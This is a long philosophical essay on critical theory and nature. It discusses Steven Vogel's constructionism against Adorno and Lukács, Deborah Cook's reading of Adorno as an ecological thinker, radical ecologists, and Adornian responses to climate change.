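The Norfolk Broads, a group of shallow lakes in eastern England, show how far apart the Hegelian and romantic views are. Almost everyone thought the lakes were natural until the 1950s, when the botanist Joyce Lambert and her colleagues showed that they were flooded medieval peat diggings. The discovery was progress for a Hegelian, since people now recognised their own work in what they had taken for nature, but it disappointed a romantic who went there to get away from human works. Andrew Feenberg sums up the difficulty as "You cannot have it both ways" in *A Fresh Look at Lukács*, a sympathetic discussion of Vogel's book.

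In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács calls nature "a social category", but he also limits dialectical method to society and criticises Friedrich Engels for extending it to nature. On this account, the methods of natural science are legitimate for studying nature and mislead only when people apply them to society. Vogel calls this the misapplication thesis. In a passage that the blog post *Review of Against Nature by Steve Vogel* (2014) quotes at length, Vogel asks why the methods are so easy to misapply. If scientific detachment hides the part that knowers play in producing what they know, that should be a fault in natural science too. And if Lukács exempts nature from the argument, he is left with Kant's thing-in-itself, a reality apart from all our knowing, which is where he had criticised the German philosophers for getting stuck.

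Vogel finds the same problem in Adorno. Adorno insists that nature is always mediated, meaning that people never meet it untouched by concepts and history. Yet the nonidentical, whatever concepts fail to capture in a thing, seems to be untouched in just this way. Cassegard (2016), in *Deborah Cook on Adorno and nature*, reports Vogel's objection as a charge of self-contradiction, but it is stronger as a dilemma. If human practice has had no part in the nonidentical, nobody can say anything about it, including that people dominate it. If practice has shaped it entirely, reconciliation with nature is only reconciliation with our own products, and recognising them as ours would be enough.

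Vogel takes the Hegelian side and wants people to take the social construction of nature "literally", as something they do with their hands as well as their ideas. He draws on philosophers and sociologists of science who had described how much laboratory work goes into a scientific fact. He concludes that human beings are central to environmental ethics because they build the environment and so are responsible for it, even if other things have value too. People can discuss and decide whether a wetland has value of its own. Here he improves on Habermas, who seems to leave nature with only instrumental value. He also spares environmentalists the argument over whether a place is wild enough to deserve care. They can call for clean water in the Broads, for example, even though people dug them.

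The step from making to responsibility is open to doubt. People have duties to things they never made, such as a foundling on the doorstep, and the "we" who build the environment are not a single builder. The owner of a coal-fired power station has built much more of it than a rice farmer in Bangladesh. The 2014 blog post, which is hostile and often rude, objects instead that Vogel conflates practice with labour. It defends Adorno's dislike of a society organised around work by citing Marx, who placed freedom in the time left over from necessary labour. Vogel and Adorno do differ here. For Vogel, people are at home in the world when they see it as their work, whereas the person floating in "Sur l'eau" is at peace and has produced nothing.

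### The wooden house

Vogel next objected to the word "nature" itself. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Why Nature Has No Place in Environmental Philosophy* (2014) summarises a 2011 chapter in which he calls the concept so ambiguous that environmental philosophers would do better without it. *Thinking Like a Mall* (2015) develops this argument by discussing Bill McKibben, the American environmentalist who announced "the end of nature" in 1989 because human influence had reached everywhere. Vogel notes that "nature" can mean whatever is free of human influence, in which case it is already gone and any attempt to protect it would be more influence. It can also mean everything that obeys physical laws, in which case nothing people do could harm it. Denison University's *Professor Steve Vogel Thinks Malls are Part of 'Nature'* (2015) applies the second meaning to buildings, which should count as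 natural if spider webs and beaver dams do.

This argument overlooks differences of degree. People still use the word "quiet" even though no room is perfectly silent, and a salt marsh can be freer of human influence than a golf course without being entirely free of it. Vogel's view that "nothing in nature is separate from human society", which Anderson quotes in a review of *Thinking Like a Mall*, may well be true, but it is compatible with such differences.

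Vogel uses his own wooden house to argue that it makes no sense to speak of raw material that exists before people work on it. The wood may seem natural, but lumberjacks cut it from trees that foresters had planted, and the seedlings came from trees that earlier foresters had tended. Even in the old-growth forests, Native Americans logged and burned. Vogel refuses to look for an "Ur-tree" that nobody had touched, because "trees are built of other trees."

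Frølund (2020), in *Environmentalism Without Nature?*, answers that wood has existed for some 360 million years, which is far longer than there have been foresters. Vogel can reply that he is talking about the environment people live in, and he does allow that things can exist independently of us. But he also says that we have "had a hand in producing" everything around us, and having a hand in something is less than building it. A forester decides where a spruce will stand and when it will be felled, but not that it will make wood. In Norfolk, likewise, the diggers made the holes, but the peat had been forming for thousands of years without them.

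Frølund adds that environmentalists need some idea of what would have happened without people, or they cannot tell which changes people caused. Climate scientists make this comparison when they work out how much of a heatwave is due to emissions. Vogel needs the comparison more than most, since he wants to hold people responsible for what they have built.

Vogel's chapter on artifacts brings back the idea of something independent of people. He argues there that we do not control the world we construct. A baker, for example, relies on processes in millions of yeast cells that she neither understands nor directs. The Center City Mall in Columbus, Ohio, opened in 1989 to revive the downtown, but it went into a decline that its planners had not foreseen and was demolished about twenty years after it opened. Frølund collects the passages in which Vogel uses the word "nature", mostly in quotation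 marks, for whatever in an artifact goes beyond anyone's intentions, and in which Vogel admits that people could do nothing without it. Frølund accuses Vogel of holding two conflicting positions, because Vogel needs nature to be independent of people to be a materialist and dependent on them to be a constructionist.

The two are compatible if constructing means shaping something that has properties of its own, as bakers do. But then every product contains something its makers did not put there, which is close to what Adorno had been saying. Vogel himself compares this "nature" to Adorno's nonidentity, but he treats it only as a reminder to be modest about plans, with no further claim on people.

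Vogel thinks no individual can put things right, because a market leads people into outcomes that none of them wants. For example, a commuter who gives up her car while everybody else keeps driving sits on a slow bus in the same traffic. So he wants people to plan together as a "self-consciously organized collective" that decides by discussion what sort of environment to live in. A friendly review of his book *Thinking Like a Mall* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that he gives no example of such a democracy and doesn't suggest how to create one.

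### Replies to Vogel

In *Adorno on Nature*, Cook replies, in a passage Cassegard quotes, that Vogel never defines "the social" yet makes everything depend on it. Adorno held that society consists partly of things that are not social, so it cannot be the ground of everything else. Cassegard adds that if society is itself a construction, one has to ask what constructed it, and if it isn't, it has a solidity that Vogel denies to everything else. In his 2012 review of Cook's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nelson summarises her point that natural and social objects are both mediated, and that neither nature nor society is simply given in a way that would allow the other to be reduced to it.

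This answers half of the dilemma. Vogel argues that because people know nature only through their practices, their practices produce it, but this does not follow. Astronomers know the smaller moons of Neptune only through instruments, but the instruments did not make the moons. By 2015 Vogel had moved somewhat closer to Cook's view. He writes, "The environment is socially constructed; society is environmentally constructed," and Cook could accept most of this.

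The other half of Vogel's case is harder to answer, because Adorno still has to say which part of a thing is nature. Omar Dahbour quotes a definition from Adorno's lectures of 1964, where nature is "in the first instance" whatever people encounter without experiencing it as something they have mediated themselves. This is also a good description of what Vogel means by alienation. The Broads fitted the definition until borings by Lambert's team showed that people had dug them, and a stock market fits it too. The definition therefore covers second nature as well as first, and repeating that nature is nonidentical does not distinguish the two.

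Feenberg does better by defending Lukács. Traders who grasp that their own panic is driving a price down can agree to act differently and so change the "law" of the market, but hydrologists cannot change how water flows by learning how much the interests of dam builders have shaped their science. Finding out that our knowledge has social sources therefore does not always let us remake the thing known. Feenberg accepts that some science collapses when people see where it came from, as the racial science of the late nineteenth century did. For him, nature is what continues to resist after such an examination. The boundary of nature may move as knowledge changes, but there need not be an unknowable thing-in-itself behind it.

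Lukács had said something similar in a reply to his critics, written in about 1925 but held unpublished in Moscow archives until 1996, the year *Against Nature* appeared. He explains there that when he called nature a social category, he meant only the knowledge of nature, and that nature and its laws "self-evidently" existed before society. Feenberg (2021), in *Lukács's two concepts of nature*, still finds it unclear whether the 1923 book means nature as scientists represent it or nature as people meet it in their work.

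Feenberg's test gives "nature" a definite meaning without requiring that nature be untouched by humans, which is enough to escape Vogel's dilemma. The test does not help with reconciliation, since Lukács expected people to go on dealing with nature technically even under socialism. Feenberg agrees with Vogel about technology, where design clearly depends on human choices and people can change it once they see this.

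Nelson is less successful against Vogel than against Habermas. He argues that if nature were purely a construct, society would control it completely and no environmental crisis could arise. But the mall was a construct, and its failure still surprised everyone. Otherwise Nelson mostly restates Adorno's view that nature exceeds whatever people make of it, which Vogel accepts by 2015.

Since then, critical theorists have become more willing to talk about nature again. Heinze's *The Aesthetics of Natural History* (2023) was one of sixteen responses to a manifesto for "critical naturalism" in the journal *Krisis*. *The Nature of Critique* (2024) argues against the habit, which Vogel shares, of exposing whatever looks natural as a product of society. Its example, which draws on the critic Jonathan Crary, is sleep. The idea that natural limits are constructs suits an economy that requires people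 to be available at all hours. Sleeping eight hours in one stretch may be a modern convention, but night-shift workers still have to sleep. The article uses Adorno's idea of natural history to argue that such limits can help change society, and that critics need not always treat them as barriers to remove.

This is more than a restatement, because it finds a use for the concept of nature that Vogel's proposal would take away. He could answer that the need for sleep is one more case of material resisting its user. But workers who defend their sleep are telling the manager that his plan wrongs them even if it works, as well as warning him that it may fail. Still, being natural cannot be the whole reason to defend a limit, since death in childbirth was a natural limit for most of history and nobody should want it back. Sleep is worth defending because of what happens to people who go without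 it.

The same point applies to things people have made. Breeders have built the modern broiler chicken about as thoroughly as anyone has built an animal, and it gains weight so fast that its legs often fail. Vogel is right that the breeders are responsible for this, and that nobody has to prove the bird is natural before objecting. But the breeders did not make its pain bad, since the same pain would be just as bad in a wild jungle fowl.

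## Deborah Cook's case for Adorno as an ecological thinker

Deborah Cook, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, thinks Adorno can explain why people keep exploiting nature so hard when their survival no longer requires it. Breeders, for example, could raise sturdier chickens without letting anyone starve. Reeves (2013), in *Deborah Cook, Adorno on Nature*, recalls that scholars had long concentrated on Adorno's aesthetics and his attack on the culture industry, and that Habermas thought his constant references to nature misguided and mystical. Cook's *Adorno on Nature* (2011) focuses on those references. She argues that the project of natural history connects his theory of knowledge, psychology, social theory and ethics.

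### Survival after scarcity

Cook presents Adorno as a materialist who reduces neither nature to history nor history to nature. The Italian Marxist Sebastiano Timpanaro had accused the Frankfurt School of hostility to materialism and a drift towards religion. As Nelson explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cook replies that Adorno followed Marx, who gave nature priority over mind but also thought that societies disguise it. A famine shows why a materialist might want both halves of this view. People starve because their bodies need food, whatever they think, and because grain is sold at a price they cannot pay, so an explanation that mentions only the weather or only the market is incomplete.

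In *The One and the Many*, Cook (2010) takes up Horkheimer and Adorno's comparison of reason to a bear's teeth. Both help an animal survive, but reason turned out to be much the better tool. In a passage Reeves quotes, Cook writes that technology has made self-preservation "virtually easy", yet people still spend most of their lives producing and consuming things. She must mean that self-preservation could be easy, because in the chapter *Adorno and radical ecology* (2011) she points to the hundreds of millions who suffer from malnutrition and preventable disease.

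The drive to survive persists because capitalism makes each person's living depend on competing with others. A dairy farmer with eighty cows may have enough, but if her neighbours expand and the price of milk falls, she has to expand too or sell up. Millions of such decisions damage the soil, water and climate that everyone needs to survive.

Cook reads Adorno as wanting to redirect self-preservation rather than renounce it. He argues that reason should aim to preserve the whole species, "upon which the survival of each individual literally depends". Cook concludes that acting self-interestedly no longer serves people's interests.

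This fails as an appeal to self-interest. An eighty-year-old oil executive will not live to see the worst of the warming, and a trawler captain who halves his catch while everyone else keeps fishing loses income without saving the cod. Cook's better argument is her further claim that preserving humanity requires a rational organisation of society. If the authorities enforce quotas, the captain can look after himself without ruining the stock. This is a good reason to change institutions that set individual survival against the survival of the species, but people also need a moral reason to act for those not yet born.

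### Reflection or sublimation

Cook thinks people cannot redirect the survival drive until they recognise it in themselves. On this point Adorno relied on Freud, who held that the ego, the part of the mind that plans and copes with reality, grew out of the drives. According to Flodin (2013), in *Review of Deborah Cook's Adorno on Nature*, Adorno considered the separation between ego and drives real, because the ego can do things that instinct alone cannot, such as keeping a fast. He also considered it false, because the ego developed from the drives it controls, and he thought people who deny this make themselves less free. Adorno criticised Freud for neglecting society's role in making people renounce their drives.

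In his lectures on moral philosophy, Adorno says that people stop being merely a piece of nature only once they recognise that they are a piece of nature. A man who snaps at his children every evening before supper, for example, is controlled by his hunger as long as he blames the children. Once he notices that he is hungry, he can eat something. Cook applies the same reasoning to societies, which might change their destructive behaviour if they recognised the survival drive behind it.

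Cook (2007), in *Nature, red in tooth and claw*, defends this account against Joel Whitebook, an American philosopher and psychoanalyst who thinks Adorno needs the concept of sublimation. In sublimation, people redirect their drives towards aims that society approves of, as when an aggressive boy grows up to be a surgeon. According to Beardsworth (2007), in *From nature in love*, Whitebook's idea is attractive because the ego could take in its impulses and grow without doing violence to them. Adorno wrote that "Artists do not sublimate". According to *Childhood experience and the image of utopia*, Whitebook suggests that Adorno rejected sublimation because he feared that tamed impulses would produce conformist art.

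Cook answers that Adorno can do without sublimation, because his account of how mind developed out of nature already shows how the ego could gain control over the drives without disowning them. She is right to be suspicious of social approval, because a society bent on dominating nature will approve of whatever outlets for the drives help it to do so, such as a career in strip mining, and the concept of sublimation provides no way to criticise them. But a follower of Whitebook can reply that insight often doesn't change behaviour, since most smokers know why they smoke and still continue.

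Beardsworth considers Whitebook's version of sublimation underdeveloped. Allen (2021) turns instead to the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein, for whom the ego becomes stronger by gradually taking back the parts of the mind it had split off. This change in the whole person seems closer to what Cook needs than reflection alone.

### Naess, Bookchin and Merchant

Cook's last chapter compares Adorno with three radical ecologists. She thinks all three share his view that people need to recognise their affinity with nature and change society. In the *Conclusion* (2011) to her book, she argues that they also emphasise the unity of nature at the expense of its diversity.

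The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess (1912–2009) founded deep ecology, which holds that living things have value in themselves, whatever their use to people. He thought that as people mature they identify with more and more of the living world, until protecting a river feels like protecting themselves. Adorno also wanted people to see themselves as part of nature. But in his personal philosophy, Ecosophy T, Naess held that life is fundamentally one, although he allowed for debate about the limits of this unity. Adorno thought people have an affinity with nature but are not identical with it. Someone who defends a river because she feels at one with it may overlook the danger of it flooding her home.

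Murray Bookchin (1921–2006), an American anarchist, argued in his social ecology that people came to dominate nature because they had first dominated one another, and that saving nature therefore requires a society without hierarchy. Adorno agreed that the two forms of domination are connected, but in *Negative Dialectics* he describes control over nature as progressing to rule over people and then over their inner nature, roughly the reverse of Bookchin's order. *Redeeming Reason* traces the corruption of reason to social domination, which makes Adorno sound more like Bookchin. This may not be a coincidence, since Bookchin co-founded its publisher, the Institute for Social Ecology.

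Cook objects mainly to Bookchin's idea that nature contains a "latent subjectivity", which appears first in the way things react to one another and finally in human reason. On this account, a bog is an early stage of something that humans do better. Brincat and Gerber, in *The Necessity of Dialectical Naturalism*, nevertheless prefer Bookchin to Marcuse because he makes the relation between people and nature more central. Cook's objection can also be raised against her own view, since she writes that people have suppressed nature's "autotelic powers", its ability to pursue its own purposes. An oak can grow towards the light without being a subject, but it is unclear what purposes a whole landscape would have.

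Carolyn Merchant, an American historian and ecofeminist, argued in *The Death of Nature* (1980) that Europeans had once pictured the earth as a living mother and so hesitated to mine it. In her account, the scientific revolution replaced this picture with that of a machine, and the same way of thinking helped to keep women subordinate. Her account of Bacon overlaps with Horkheimer and Adorno's. Stubenrauch (2026), in *Regressing to Nature*, adds that Horkheimer and Adorno mainly examined how detachment from nature affected the person who detached himself, and that ecofeminists shifted the emphasis of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to what he then did to nature, women and colonised peoples.

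Merchant later proposed that people treat nature as a partner. Cook replies that this makes people and nature identical, and she finds the same mistake in Merchant's use of the physicist David Bohm, who thought that living and lifeless matter both come from a single moving whole. The criticism of partnership seems unfair, because Merchant says she recognises differences, and partners such as a horse and rider need not be alike. A more serious problem is that a river cannot refuse the terms of a partnership, as partners usually can.

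Ecologists often describe their ideal as "unity in diversity". Cook treats this as a problem about solidarity, namely how different beings can belong together without the whole suppressing the parts. The market fails at this because it treats individuals as interchangeable. In his lectures on history, Adorno warned that even if people overcame their selfish interests for the sake of the species, the species might become a new power over them. A government would exercise this kind of power if it flooded an inhabited valley for low-carbon electricity and told the villagers that humanity needed it. Adorno called the problem one "of the greatest possible gravity" and did not claim to have solved it.

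Cook hopes for forms of solidarity in which people pursue common goals and remain different. Campaigns sometimes achieve this. Farmers may oppose an opencast mine to protect their wells, a parish to protect its graveyard and birdwatchers to protect the kestrels, without having to adopt one another's reasons. Cook wants solidarity to include non-human suffering too, which is harder because kestrels cannot negotiate. She does not explain how to settle a conflict in which the farmers and the kestrels need the same field.

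### Animals, mimesis and activism

Cook writes that people "will continue to behave like other animals" as long as survival instincts shape their behaviour. Flodin objects that Adorno did not think of animals as slaves to instinct. In her reading, people who deny their own animality come to resemble the false picture of animals they formed to feel superior. Adorno also used the word *Tierähnlichkeit*, or likeness to animals, for something people could benefit from acknowledging. If they did, they might see what they share with animals and how far animals exceed human definitions of them, and humans and animals could each develop in their own way.

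In "Sur l'eau", Adorno presents the idleness of floating on the water "like an animal" as an image of freedom, which supports Flodin. But he also remarks that a singing bird can only obey. That supports Cook and shows he was less consistent than Flodin suggests. Flodin is still right about the animals, because a lion usually sleeps after it has eaten, and the runaway acquisitiveness Cook describes is peculiar to humans.

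Nelson thinks Cook relies too much on concepts and underrates mimesis. Cook was resisting interpreters who turn Adorno into a philosopher of feeling, and she argues that felt experience needs concepts to become articulate. Nelson replies that reason acknowledges the priority of the object in the first place because reason has a sensuous, mimetic core. For example, a shepherd may notice that a ewe is standing oddly before he knows what is wrong. Cook could rightly answer that he still needs the concept of foot rot to treat the animal, but he would not have looked for a concept without that first response.

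Reeves admires the book but complains that Cook never shows how Adorno's way of thinking would make people mindful of nature in practice, or why this should give anyone hope. Cook regards green lifestyle choices and democratic politics as dead ends and calls environmental activism "largely impotent". She falls back on a line Adorno borrowed from the English philosopher F. H. Bradley: "where everything is bad, it must be good to know the worst".

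Cook's defence is that if things really are as bad as Adorno claims, wishing they were better is no objection. This is a sound reply to readers who merely find the book depressing, but it does not show that things are that bad, and the verdict on activism and democracy looks too sweeping. In 1987, after years of pressure from scientists and campaigners, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Cook could say that industry had affordable substitutes for those chemicals and did not have to give up growth. That would explain why climate change is harder to stop, but she would also be conceding that ordinary politics sometimes works.

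Dahbour, in *From Political Ecology to Critical Theory, and back again*, makes a similar complaint about critical theory in general. He thinks ideas such as the "remembrance of nature" prompt further thought but give environmentalists little they can use. Because the critical theorists lacked an ethical theory, environmentalists had to find ideas such as sustainability and sufficiency elsewhere.

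### Adorno and climate change

In *Critical Naturalism*, the manifesto to which Heinze responded, Gregoratto, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2022) argue that critical theorists should study how nature works within society as well as expose false appeals to it. The two tasks can support each other. For example, critics use biology against a social prejudice when they show that human races have no biological basis. Gregoratto and colleagues also argue that Horkheimer and Adorno, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, saw that dominating nature leads to domination in society but did not consider that it could also harm people through environmental disasters and epidemics.

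This is fair to the 1944 book but less fair to Adorno's later work. Cook quotes a passage from *Negative Dialectics* in which Adorno describes a widespread fear that people's growing power over nature may help cause the disaster they wanted it to prevent. In an essay on Samuel Beckett's play *Endgame*, Adorno imagines a man-made disaster after which nothing grows. However, he was probably thinking of nuclear war, which someone has to start deliberately, rather than unintended damage such as the thawing of the permafrost.

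Heinze asks whether nature's reaction amounts to a "second dialectic" of domination, with the same kind of necessity as the one Horkheimer and Adorno described. He looks for an answer in art. Drawing on Schelling and Adorno, he argues that artworks can reveal what nature is at a particular time, because unconscious and natural processes help shape them along with the artist's intentions. He therefore wants critical naturalists to develop an aesthetics that covers artefacts as well as landscapes.

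The work of Edward Burtynsky, the Canadian photographer of mines and quarries, suits Reno's argument. One of his best-known pictures shows bright orange waste from an Ontario nickel mine running through black ground. Reno thinks such photographs can push viewers to apply his standard of missed possibilities and to reconsider what they mean by self-preservation. A viewer might wonder, for instance, how else people could have got their nickel, or whether they needed so much. Art alone can't establish which of nature's reactions people could have avoided, so answering Heinze's question also requires climate science and economic history.

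Reno also claims that nature cannot be realised until "our species understands itself as a species". The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty doubts that people can experience themselves as a species, although they can infer that they belong to one. Chakrabarty did much to draw the humanities' attention to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence, and he borrowed the idea of a "negative universal history" from Adorno. He uses the phrase for a history that unites people through a shared sense of catastrophe without assigning them a common identity.

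Guetti (2025), in *Before the Beginning and After the End of Nature*, argues that Adorno would have rejected the idea of a new age. Adorno spoke of "the permanence of catastrophe", and Guetti thinks that talk of nature and history merging in the Anthropocene wrongly implies that they were properly separate before. The argument has force for people who lost their land and most of their relatives to colonisation centuries ago, because the catastrophe is not new to them. But it understates how much harder some physical damage is to reverse. A community can reflood a drained marsh within a few years, whereas a melted ice sheet would take many thousands of years to return.

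*Reconciliation with nature* (2019) asks whether Adorno's concepts of self-reflection and self-preservation need rethinking if some environmental damage is permanent. Gregoratto and colleagues hold that global warming has passed a point of no return and become a "permanent catastrophe". This is true of some effects, such as sea level rise, which will continue for centuries. But further warming still depends mainly on future emissions.

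Reno's standard of missed possibilities also still applies after an irreversible loss. Hunters killed the last known breeding pair of great auks in 1844, so reconciliation with that species is no longer possible. People can still recognise that the hunters could have spared the birds, and apply this to the puffins. Since Adorno never thought of reconciliation as the recovery of an earlier state, a changed climate does not rule it out. But it weakens his favourite image of hope, a run of cloudless southern days, because such days may now be a heatwave.

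Stubenrauch asks why people who know all this do so little about it. Eco-Marxists such as John Bellamy Foster blame a "metabolic rift", in which capitalism breaks the exchanges between society and nature that sustain human life. Foster considers *Dialectic of Enlightenment* useless here because it deals with the collapse of politics and overlooks the effects on nature. Stubenrauch grants that the book is mainly about politics, but he thinks political failure is part of the climate crisis. Horkheimer and Adorno describe people who have distanced themselves from nature, long to be close to it again, and accept poor substitutes. Stubenrauch considers "sustainable" shopping one such substitute because it combines a pleasant purchase with the feeling of caring for the planet, and so relieves alarm that might have led to political action.

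When such promises disappoint, or when green policies threaten people's jobs, some turn to the more aggressive satisfactions that fascism offered. Stubenrauch's examples include drivers who "roll coal", deliberately blowing black smoke from their diesel trucks, and politicians who deny climate change and blame migrants instead. This corrects Cook's hopes in one respect, because feeling closer to nature and to their own drives can make people easier to govern.

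Stubenrauch gives no evidence that buyers of sustainable goods become less active in politics. They may become more active, since someone who has just bought a heat pump may want the government to subsidise more of them. When a coal miner votes against closing her pit, Cook's account of self-preservation explains the vote more simply than a thwarted longing for nature does, because she earns her living there.
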